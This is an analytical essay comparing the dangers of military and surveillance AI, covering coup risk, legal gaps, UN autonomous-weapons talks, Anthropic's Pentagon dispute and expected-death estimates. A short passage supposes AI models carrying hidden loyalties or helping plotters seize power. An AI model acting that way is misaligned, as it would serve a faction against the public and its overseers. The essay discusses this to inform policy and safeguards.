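Replacing people with software could make a coup more likely to succeed. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. Replacing 15 of them with software that always obeys raises it to 59%. Real commanders' decisions aren't independent, because they watch what the others do. A few early refusals could stop a coup, or a few early successes could make everyone else give in.

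Surveillance would help the plotters find officers who might resist before those officers could organise, but it couldn't arrest them or hold a parliament building. This route to catastrophe therefore also needs automated force, such as armed drones and police robots, so it is as much a danger from military AI as from surveillance. No army can yet do without most of its people, because drones can kill a guard but can't search a building or run a prison. A ruler who monitors his soldiers closely enough to punish any hint of disloyalty might get some of the benefit of automated force much sooner. China's treatment of its grid workers is a mild version of this.

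In 2008, Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country with an AI breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the world. The same objection applies, less strongly, to a small group inside a company, because a coup in one country might take days and a rival laboratory might need months to catch up. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. Armies could also make sure no one person controls all their automated weapons. That seems worth doing even if the risk is small, because an army that let one officer command everything would also be vulnerable to an ordinary coup.

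### Could surveillance prevent a catastrophe?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that more surveillance might save lives. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been good or mixed, but a future one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Nuclear weapons require material that is hard to make. If anyone could have built one in a kitchen instead, governments might have had no way to save their cities except by watching everybody.

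If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 8,200 people worldwide. A police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss 82, any of whom could destroy a city. This is why Bostrom considers near-total surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer. He doesn't claim that a black ball exists or recommend building such a system now, and he accepts that a government could abuse it.

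False alarms would also be a problem for this system. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of people, officers would have about 82 million innocent suspects to check. The error rate might be much lower, because a home-made bomb leaves clearer traces than a disloyal thought, but it would have to be extremely low for officers to check everyone flagged.

Caplan already feared in 2008 that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He estimated that going from many countries to one would raise the risk of totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%, so doomsday would have to be quite likely to justify the change. He conceded that if humanity were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

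Monitoring dangerous materials would often be better than monitoring everyone. Inspectors already monitor uranium, and companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a deadly virus. These checks don't require anyone to wear a camera and would be of little use to a dictator looking for his critics. But they would fail against a weapon that needed only ordinary ingredients, which is the case Bostrom worries about most.

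## How do laws, contracts and risk lists divide military from surveillance AI?

Laws divide military from surveillance AI mostly by who uses a system and why, so the same drone can face strict limits when the police fly it and almost none when an intelligence service does. The largest gap is peacetime surveillance for national security. The EU's AI Act excludes it, and neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's weapons policy covers it. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two more years on rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. AI companies have tried to set limits through their contracts, but in September an American appeals court let the Pentagon treat a company that insisted on such limits as a security risk.

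### Where two risk lists put them

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, began with 777 risks from 43 earlier documents. It sorts them into seven domains. The "malicious actors and misuse" domain includes one subdomain for surveillance and disinformation and another for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm, while privacy belongs to a separate domain.

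"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. It discusses surveillance mainly under malicious use, because surveillance could help a government concentrate power. It discusses autonomous weapons under the AI race, because rivals may push each other to deploy them too early. A general who buys such weapons only because the enemy has them isn't acting maliciously, but he may still make war more likely.

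A single drone that films a march, recognises a man's face and follows him home can fall into most of these categories. The matches in the last column are approximate.

| What happens | MIT repository | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The drone records where he lives and whom he meets | Privacy | Malicious use |
| The government follows thousands of its critics this way | Surveillance at scale | Malicious use |
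| An army arms the drone because a rival has armed its own | Weapons, competitive dynamics | AI race |
| The drone follows the wrong man because it recognises some faces poorly | Unequal performance, lack of robustness | Organisational risks |
| The operator trusts the match and fires | Overreliance | Organisational risks |

Lists like these help people notice risks they might have missed, but counting the entries can't show whether military or surveillance AI is more dangerous. This one drone falls into seven of the repository's subdomains, and an entry about a war that kills a billion people counts the same as one about a leaked address.

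The repository also has no obvious place for an army that lawfully uses the drone against an enemy soldier. Nobody in that case is a malicious actor, and the software may work perfectly, but a strike on the intended person can still widen a war, as the killing of Khamenei did. The AI race category fits this case better because it doesn't require anyone to break a rule or make a mistake.

### Three sets of rules for one drone

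The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts surveillance more directly than most laws. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnap victims, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating people suspected of serious crimes. It also bans anyone from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

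But the Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. Its preamble gives two main reasons: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for military AI. If an army lent its drone to the police for a football match, the Act would apply to that use. A government might avoid the Act by calling the monitoring of protesters a matter of national security, though a court could disagree.

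International humanitarian law, the law of war, governs attacks. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These rules also apply to autonomous weapons, but only in an armed conflict, and they barely cover months of filming that lead to no attack. They are relevant to surveillance mostly because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab was an intelligence failure, and it became a possible violation of the law of war when somebody relied on it to fire missiles.

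Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is narrower still. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It doesn't ban any of them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is internal policy, a later secretary could rewrite it without asking Congress.

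In the table, the AI Act matters only for drones in the EU, and the directive only for American ones.

| Who uses the drone, and how | EU AI Act | Humanitarian law | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police identify a man by his face at a march | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A spy agency follows him purely for national security | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
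| An army follows him during a war, with an unarmed drone | Doesn't apply | Applies mainly if an attack follows | Doesn't apply |
| A crew selects him and fires | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies, usually without senior review |
| The drone selects and attacks him by itself | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies, usually with senior review |

None of the three covers the spy agency's drone. Human rights treaties and national privacy laws may still protect the man, but how far they apply varies. The United States, for example, has long denied that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights binds it outside its territory.

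The rules also have a gap for software that proposes targets. A program like Lavender isn't a weapon, so a policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover it. Humanitarian law holds the commander who orders an attack responsible, but it sets no maximum error rate for the target list the commander uses. Some lawyers argue that the duty to review new weapons and methods of warfare should cover such programs, but states haven't agreed on this.

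Armed police drones used outside a war are a third case. The AI Act would cover their facial recognition, but human rights law would govern any shooting, because humanitarian law doesn't apply to ordinary policing.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

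An expert group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a list of elements for a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the list's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on cuts, and the final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. It also covered only humanitarian law, while an earlier draft had covered all international law.

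That last cut affects whether the agreement covers policing as well as war. An agreement based only on humanitarian law wouldn't govern a police force that used an autonomous weapon against rioters. It also wouldn't cover most criminals, even though the UN's human rights office warned before the conference that criminal organisations could increasingly get weapons that target people, according to Anews.

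Most governments wanted to go further, and on 29 October 163 states voted for a UN resolution urging negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the same five. Both articles describe this as a General Assembly vote, but the Red Cross places it in the Assembly's First Committee. Every UN member sits on that committee, so the count is a good guide to governments' opinion.

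The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible.

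The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted governments to finish a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The campaign groups that wrote with Human Rights Watch before the conference had asked for a one-year mandate. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, with limits on the rest.

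By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 members of the CCW, about 55% of its membership. The 163 states that voted for the resolution in October included many that had not called for negotiations, and voting for a resolution requires little of a state. Support for a treaty is broad, but its opponents include several of the states most likely to build the weapons.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia most, and that Russia and the United States both want a freer hand to develop such weapons. The two governments themselves have argued for years that existing humanitarian law is enough. In early October, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, so it didn't reject all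 talks.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri told Excélsior that China keeps its position deliberately ambiguous, supporting a binding instrument once "conditions have matured". Beijing alone decides what those conditions are, so it can maintain this position indefinitely.

Even the strongest treaty under discussion would not restrict most surveillance. If governments banned weapons that choose human targets by themselves, software could still track a person and recommend killing him, as long as an officer then selected him as the target. The treaty's definition of human control would determine whether 20 seconds of checking by the officer was enough, so that definition may matter more than the ban.

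### Anthropic's two limits

Governments have been slow to set limits, and in the United States one AI company tried to set two of its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked closely with the American military before the dispute. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.)

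Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in September 2025, when the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In the petition, Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

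Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI isn't reliable enough for them. On surveillance, Amodei argued instead that the law has gaps, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. His example was mass surveillance using data that companies sell. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company, but American agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. A promise to obey the law therefore wouldn't prevent the surveillance Amodei had in mind.

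As AI gets better, the objection to using it in weapons should weaken, because a more reliable model would make fewer mistakes. The objection to surveillance should get stronger, because such a model would also be better at combining millions of purchased records into a profile of each person, unless Congress stopped the purchases. Summaries of the case sometimes merge the two reasons. For example, a March 2026 court order, published as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, describes Anthropic as saying that Claude isn't ready for safe use in either role.

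The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use the model, within the law. It also feared that restrictions a company built into its product might block work the department had authorised. A commander does need to know that a model won't refuse an order in the middle of a war. Amodei answered that the law lags behind what the software can do. That is plausible for purchased data, but his position leaves a private company deciding what the military may do until Congress acts.

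### Two courts, two answers

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the actions that President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, took against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They labelled the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March seems to have been narrower. Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

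Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, and they have reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| First decision | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin blocks the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: three judges refuse to block the designation |
| Main decision | August: Lin rules that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, and strikes the designation down | 25 September: judges uphold the designation, 2 to 1 |

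Lin called the government's evidence "slim". The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

In their September ruling, the judges found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national security work. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also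 said they had "no quarrel" with the Californian conclusions. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority took a law about hostile foreign actors and extended it to every government contractor. This is a serious worry because most developers train their models to refuse some requests. But the ruling may matter mainly for developers whose limits the Pentagon rejects, rather than those whose limits it has accepted in a contract.

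On 18 November, the government asked the court not to rehear the case, saying that it raises no broadly important legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the September ruling still stood.

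### What the other companies signed

Anthropic's competitors signed agreements that the Pentagon accepted. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all started from similar contracts, which the Pentagon's AI office announced in July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The actual payments may be far smaller. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's contract.

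The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The contracts call for prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The military may share its plans and operational problems with the companies, and the companies tell the military about the possible capabilities and risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

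The contracts don't separate surveillance from weapons. All four use a single phrase to cover refining AI models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. But "autonomous systems" could also mean unarmed vehicles, so the phrase doesn't prove that either company agreed to make autonomous weapons.

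OpenAI reportedly concluded its deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day the government moved against Anthropic. According to DW, the Pentagon announced similar agreements in May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The Decoder also lists Oracle. The agreements, as announced, allow "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

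An OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. Amodei, who runs a rival company, dismissed the deal in a leaked memo as "80% safety theater". Neither claim can be checked against the released contract, because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

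In one version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a military request. OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract omits it. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this version as the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, appears to show OpenAI accepting the version with the same number as this one. The Pentagon clearly wanted the clause, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

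OpenAI also tried to distinguish between parts of the military, saying on 2 March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), wouldn't use its services. But as Poulson points out, OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, which conducts cyberattacks. The same officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once held both posts. The contract doesn't break OpenAI's promise, but it shows how little may separate a military customer from an intelligence one.

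The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI announced also leave a lot uncovered. Both companies' limits concern domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so they don't protect foreigners from surveillance or stop a model from suggesting targets to an officer. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets in Iran even after Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he didn't know.

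## Is military AI more directly lethal than surveillance AI?

Military AI is more directly lethal than surveillance AI. When it contributes to a death, it usually does so faster, with fewer steps and fewer people in between. Its largest plausible death toll is also higher, but different systems account for the directness and the death toll. An armed drone kills directly but could hardly kill hundreds of millions of people, while AI in a nuclear warning system might contribute indirectly to billions of deaths. This comparison counts only deaths, so someone who thinks permanent oppression is nearly as bad as extinction could reasonably worry more about surveillance.

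### Six criteria

| Criterion | Military AI | Surveillance AI | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between use and death | One for an autonomous weapon, several for targeting or nuclear warning | Several, because somebody must judge, arrest and kill | Military |
| Time available to intervene | Often seconds or minutes | Usually days to years | Military |
| Whether killing is the purpose | Yes for many weapons, no for most other uses | Rarely | Military |
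| Whether people must keep cooperating | Less and less in combat | Yes, until machines can make arrests | Military |
| Largest plausible death toll | Billions, through nuclear war | Tens of millions in one country, more under a world government | Military |
| Whether survivors can recover | Probably, over decades or centuries | Fairly quickly if the regime falls, and never if it can't | Surveillance, if lock-in is possible |

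In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a Japanese destroyer's automatic gun shot down the American plane towing its practice target. The crew ejected and survived, but nobody had time to correct the mistake. By contrast, when police software in Xinjiang flagged someone, officials still had to decide whether to detain that person, and detainees then spent months or years in camps.

Surveillance AI allows more time than weapons do to correct an honest mistake, but that time helps much less when the government wants the result, because someone must be willing to use it to intervene. The camps in Xinjiang filled even though thousands of officials had the chance to object.

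The difference in purpose shows in how people describe the dangers. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes a source close to the company on why it refused to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The source feared that autonomous weapons could cause "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation", and that AI surveillance could build profiles of a whole population that violate the spirit of the constitution. All three weapons dangers could kill people, whereas the surveillance danger is a loss of rights. A weapon can also kill whether it works or fails, while surveillance software that works perfectly produces only a name or a location.

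This argument applies much more to weapons than to military AI in general. Software that schedules spare parts isn't meant to kill anyone, and missile defence is meant to save lives. Maas and colleagues warn that even intelligence-gathering and logistics might lead "circuitously" to a global catastrophe, but that is a weaker claim than saying they are directly lethal.

AI reduces the need for human cooperation in both surveillance and warfare. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale. A government can therefore do without many of its watchers, but it still needs police and guards to act on what the software finds. Armed drones replace the soldiers who would do the killing and who might refuse.

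Recovery is the one criterion on which surveillance may be worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that people could survive the collapse of civilisation, but that survival doesn't guarantee rebuilding. A nuclear war could leave a billion survivors with little food and no working power stations. A dictatorship leaves most people alive and most buildings standing, so a country can recover quickly once the regime ends. East Germany, for example, held a free election about four months after the Berlin Wall opened. The fear is that AI surveillance could prevent this kind of recovery by keeping a regime in power permanently.

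### Nuclear weapons and human decisions

The case for ranking military AI above surveillance AI relies heavily on nuclear war, which weakens the claim that military AI is more directly lethal. A false alarm from an AI warning system kills nobody unless a leader believes it and orders a launch. Police software that flags an innocent man causes harm in much the same indirect way, because other people decide what happens to him. The warning system is arguably a form of surveillance as well.

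The steps after a nuclear alarm are unusually quick and need very few people. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, and about 90 officers are on duty at any time to launch them. A president can give the order alone, and the missiles would reach Russia in about half an hour. By contrast, the Rwandan genocide took about 100 days, which was extremely fast by historical standards, and the political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part. A mass killing that needs so many people over so many weeks gives them, and other countries, far more chances to stop it.

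This only partly answers the objection. The path from a false alarm to mass death is short, but the software itself may still contribute little. It is more accurate to say that military AI can set off a very lethal process that people have already built.

### Surveillance that finds the targets

A harder objection is that much of the killing credited to military AI depends on surveillance. Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's population, and hacked traffic cameras helped Israel find Khamenei. If deaths like these are attributed to surveillance AI instead, military AI accounts for much less of the killing so far.

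Dividing these deaths between military and surveillance AI doesn't help compare them. A strike on a particular man requires both his location and a bomb, so there is no sensible way to call one 60% responsible and the other 40%. Counting each victim twice, once for each kind of AI, wouldn't show which is worse either.

A better test of direct lethality is what weapons and surveillance can each do without the other. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people, and the crews didn't need to know who lived there. Surveillance can produce a list of names and addresses, but someone has to act on that list before anyone is killed.

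Surveillance seems to matter most for selective killing, such as assassinations or the murder of one ethnic group, and least for indiscriminate killing. A nuclear explosion or a famine kills people without anyone having to identify them, and indiscriminate killing of this kind has the largest plausible death tolls. Surveillance could still help start a nuclear war by making a leader easier to kill or a missile launcher easier to find. But armed forces would be using the surveillance in those cases, so these are risks from military AI too.

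### States that kill in peacetime

Repressive governments have killed tens of millions of people outside war, so a comparison that looks only at battlefields would be badly misleading. During the Soviet Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, for example, Stalin's police executed about 680,000 people. Moscow gave each region a quota of arrests and executions, and the police chose victims partly from card files on former landowners, priests and other suspect groups.

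But better records probably wouldn't have made the total much higher. Police were given quotas before they had names to fill them, and when they ran out of people on file, they could extract more names through torture. Most of the deaths under Mao came from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, which killed perhaps 30 million people. The government took grain from the villages based on wildly inflated harvest reports. Accurate monitoring of the fields might even have saved lives, if Mao had been willing to act on it.

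The comparison depends on how many deaths AI would add. In most of these cases, the death toll depended mainly on the government's willingness to let people die, and less on the information it had. The Dutch population register is an important exception, because it probably made a genocide more thorough. AI surveillance is most concerning where a government already wants to destroy a particular group but has trouble finding its members.

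### An extra 50,000 expected deaths

A simple sum makes it easier to compare the two:

added expected deaths = chance of the event × proportional increase due to AI × deaths if it happens

Suppose there is a 5% chance over the next 20 years of a war that kills at least 10 million people, and AI raises this chance by a tenth, to 5.5%. That adds at least 50,000 expected deaths (0.05 × 0.1 × 10 million). All of them come from the 1 in 200 possible futures where AI leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

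The 5% has some support, since the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 survey gave the same chance for a nuclear event of that size by 2045. Using the median superforecaster's 1% instead would cut the answer to 10,000. The increase of a tenth is invented, and AI could actually reduce the risk.

A comparable estimate for surveillance requires estimating the chance that a government will kill a very large number of its own people outside war, the likely death toll, and how AI would affect either. Since 1945, at least two governments, Mao's and the Khmer Rouge, have killed or starved more than a million of their own people largely outside war. That is about one every 40 years, which implies a chance of about 40% over 20 years. But the Khmer Rouge fell in 1979, and no government has clearly done the same since, unless the North Korean famine of the 1990s counts, so the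 chance today may be much lower.

If such an event kills 2 million people, AI surveillance would have to raise the event's probability by 2.5 percentage points to add 50,000 expected deaths.

| Chance of a mass killing without AI | Chance needed with AI | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 250% |

At this scale, military AI isn't clearly more lethal than surveillance AI. If governments commit mass killings as often as the record since 1945 suggests, surveillance AI could match military AI's death toll with a slightly smaller proportional effect than the war example assumes. The same proportional increases would be enough if surveillance AI made mass killings deadlier instead of more likely.

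The main obstacle to this comparison is that nobody has measured AI's effect on deaths. The best evidence, from Beraja and colleagues, is about protests in China. A government that faces fewer protests may shoot fewer protesters, so surveillance could reduce the number of massacres while making the government harder to remove.

Military AI has the higher expected death toll because a war that kills "at least" 10 million people could kill far more. Suppose nine out of ten of these wars kill 10 million people, but the tenth is a nuclear war that kills 1.6 billion, about a fifth of humanity. The average death toll is then 169 million, and raising the chance of such a war by the same half a percentage point adds 845,000 expected deaths. To match this, AI surveillance would have to raise the chance of a mass killing of 2 million people by about 42 percentage points, which is very hard to believe.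 Military AI's lead in expected deaths therefore depends on a small chance of an enormous war, so someone who thinks AI has no effect on nuclear risk should be much less sure which is worse.

### Giving weight to permanent oppression

Few people would call a permanent global dictatorship harmless, even if it killed nobody, but counting only deaths treats it that way. It is hard to say how many deaths such a dictatorship should equal. The table shows how far AI surveillance would have to raise the chance of one to be as harmful as military AI in the two war examples.

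| How bad the dictatorship is | To match 50,000 deaths | To match 845,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as 10 million deaths | 1 in 200 | 1 in 12 |
| As bad as 100 million deaths | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 118 |
| As bad as the death of everyone alive | 1 in 164,000 | 1 in 9,700 |

The ranking can therefore reverse without any change in the evidence. Two people might agree that AI surveillance adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent dictatorship and that military AI adds 845,000 expected deaths, but disagree about how bad the dictatorship would be. Military AI is about eight times worse if the dictatorship would be as bad as 100 million deaths, while surveillance is almost ten times worse if it would be as bad as everyone dying.

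Including future generations makes both risks more serious, and the comparison would then depend mostly on the chances of extinction and lock-in. If military AI raised the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 by a tenth, it would add about 1 in 13,500 based on the superforecasters' tournament forecasts and 1 in 1,800 based on the experts'. Caplan's guess of 5% for a lasting totalitarian world government covers the next 1,000 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.37% by 2100, and if AI surveillance raised it by a tenth, it would add about 1 in 2,700. This falls between the two extinction figures, so these guesses don't support a confident ranking.

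However, military AI accounts for some of the added risk of a locked-in dictatorship, because a ruler who wanted to do without loyal soldiers would need automated weapons as well as surveillance. A regime that ends after 200 years should also count for much less than a permanent one if people can recover afterwards. The objection still succeeds against anyone who concludes that military AI is more important because it is more lethal, without saying how much freedom is worth.

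### Surveys of researchers and the public

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of these, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share said this about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

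The tie is limited evidence about military AI, because dangerous groups aren't armed forces and none of the eleven scenarios was about military AI as such. Also, according to the survey paper, respondents might call a scenario concerning because they think it is likely, disastrous, or both.

The group repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, dangerous groups, authoritarian control and growing inequality each concerned between 69% and 72% of respondents. The figure was 83% for false information and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

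*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and picked the three that concerned them most.

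| Question | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with no new safeguards | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Chance with practical safeguards | 12% | 11% |
| Share of experts who put it in their top three | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The figures for weapons are slightly higher each time, but the gap is too small to mean much. In the first row, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 15.1% to 27.5% and from 12.1% to 24.8%. Experts estimated only the risks they knew about, so the two columns come from slightly different groups of people. The categories are also broad. Weapons and cyberattacks include attacks by criminals, and power centralisation includes companies that grow too dominant. The survey also found that 22.1% of the experts put "disinformation and influence" in their top three. Some of that concern may be about surveillance, because the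 MIT taxonomy behind the survey groups surveillance with disinformation.

These percentages also don't measure lethality. A catastrophe in this survey could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as authoritarian lock-in, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally severe, and suggest that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. On the second line of the dictatorship table, a 1 in 2,000 chance of lock-in would be negligible if lock-in were equivalent to one million deaths, but as serious as the smaller war example if it were equivalent to 100 million.

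*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and compared their answers with a 2018 survey of the American public. In the 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 adults about 13 problems that AI might cause, including surveillance and autonomous weapons. The four that people rated highest for both likelihood and importance were surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, cyberattacks, fake content online and threats to data privacy; autonomous weapons were not among them. Most Americans had far more experience of data collection than of armed drones, and the survey took place years before the wars in Ukraine and Iran, so the order might well be different now.
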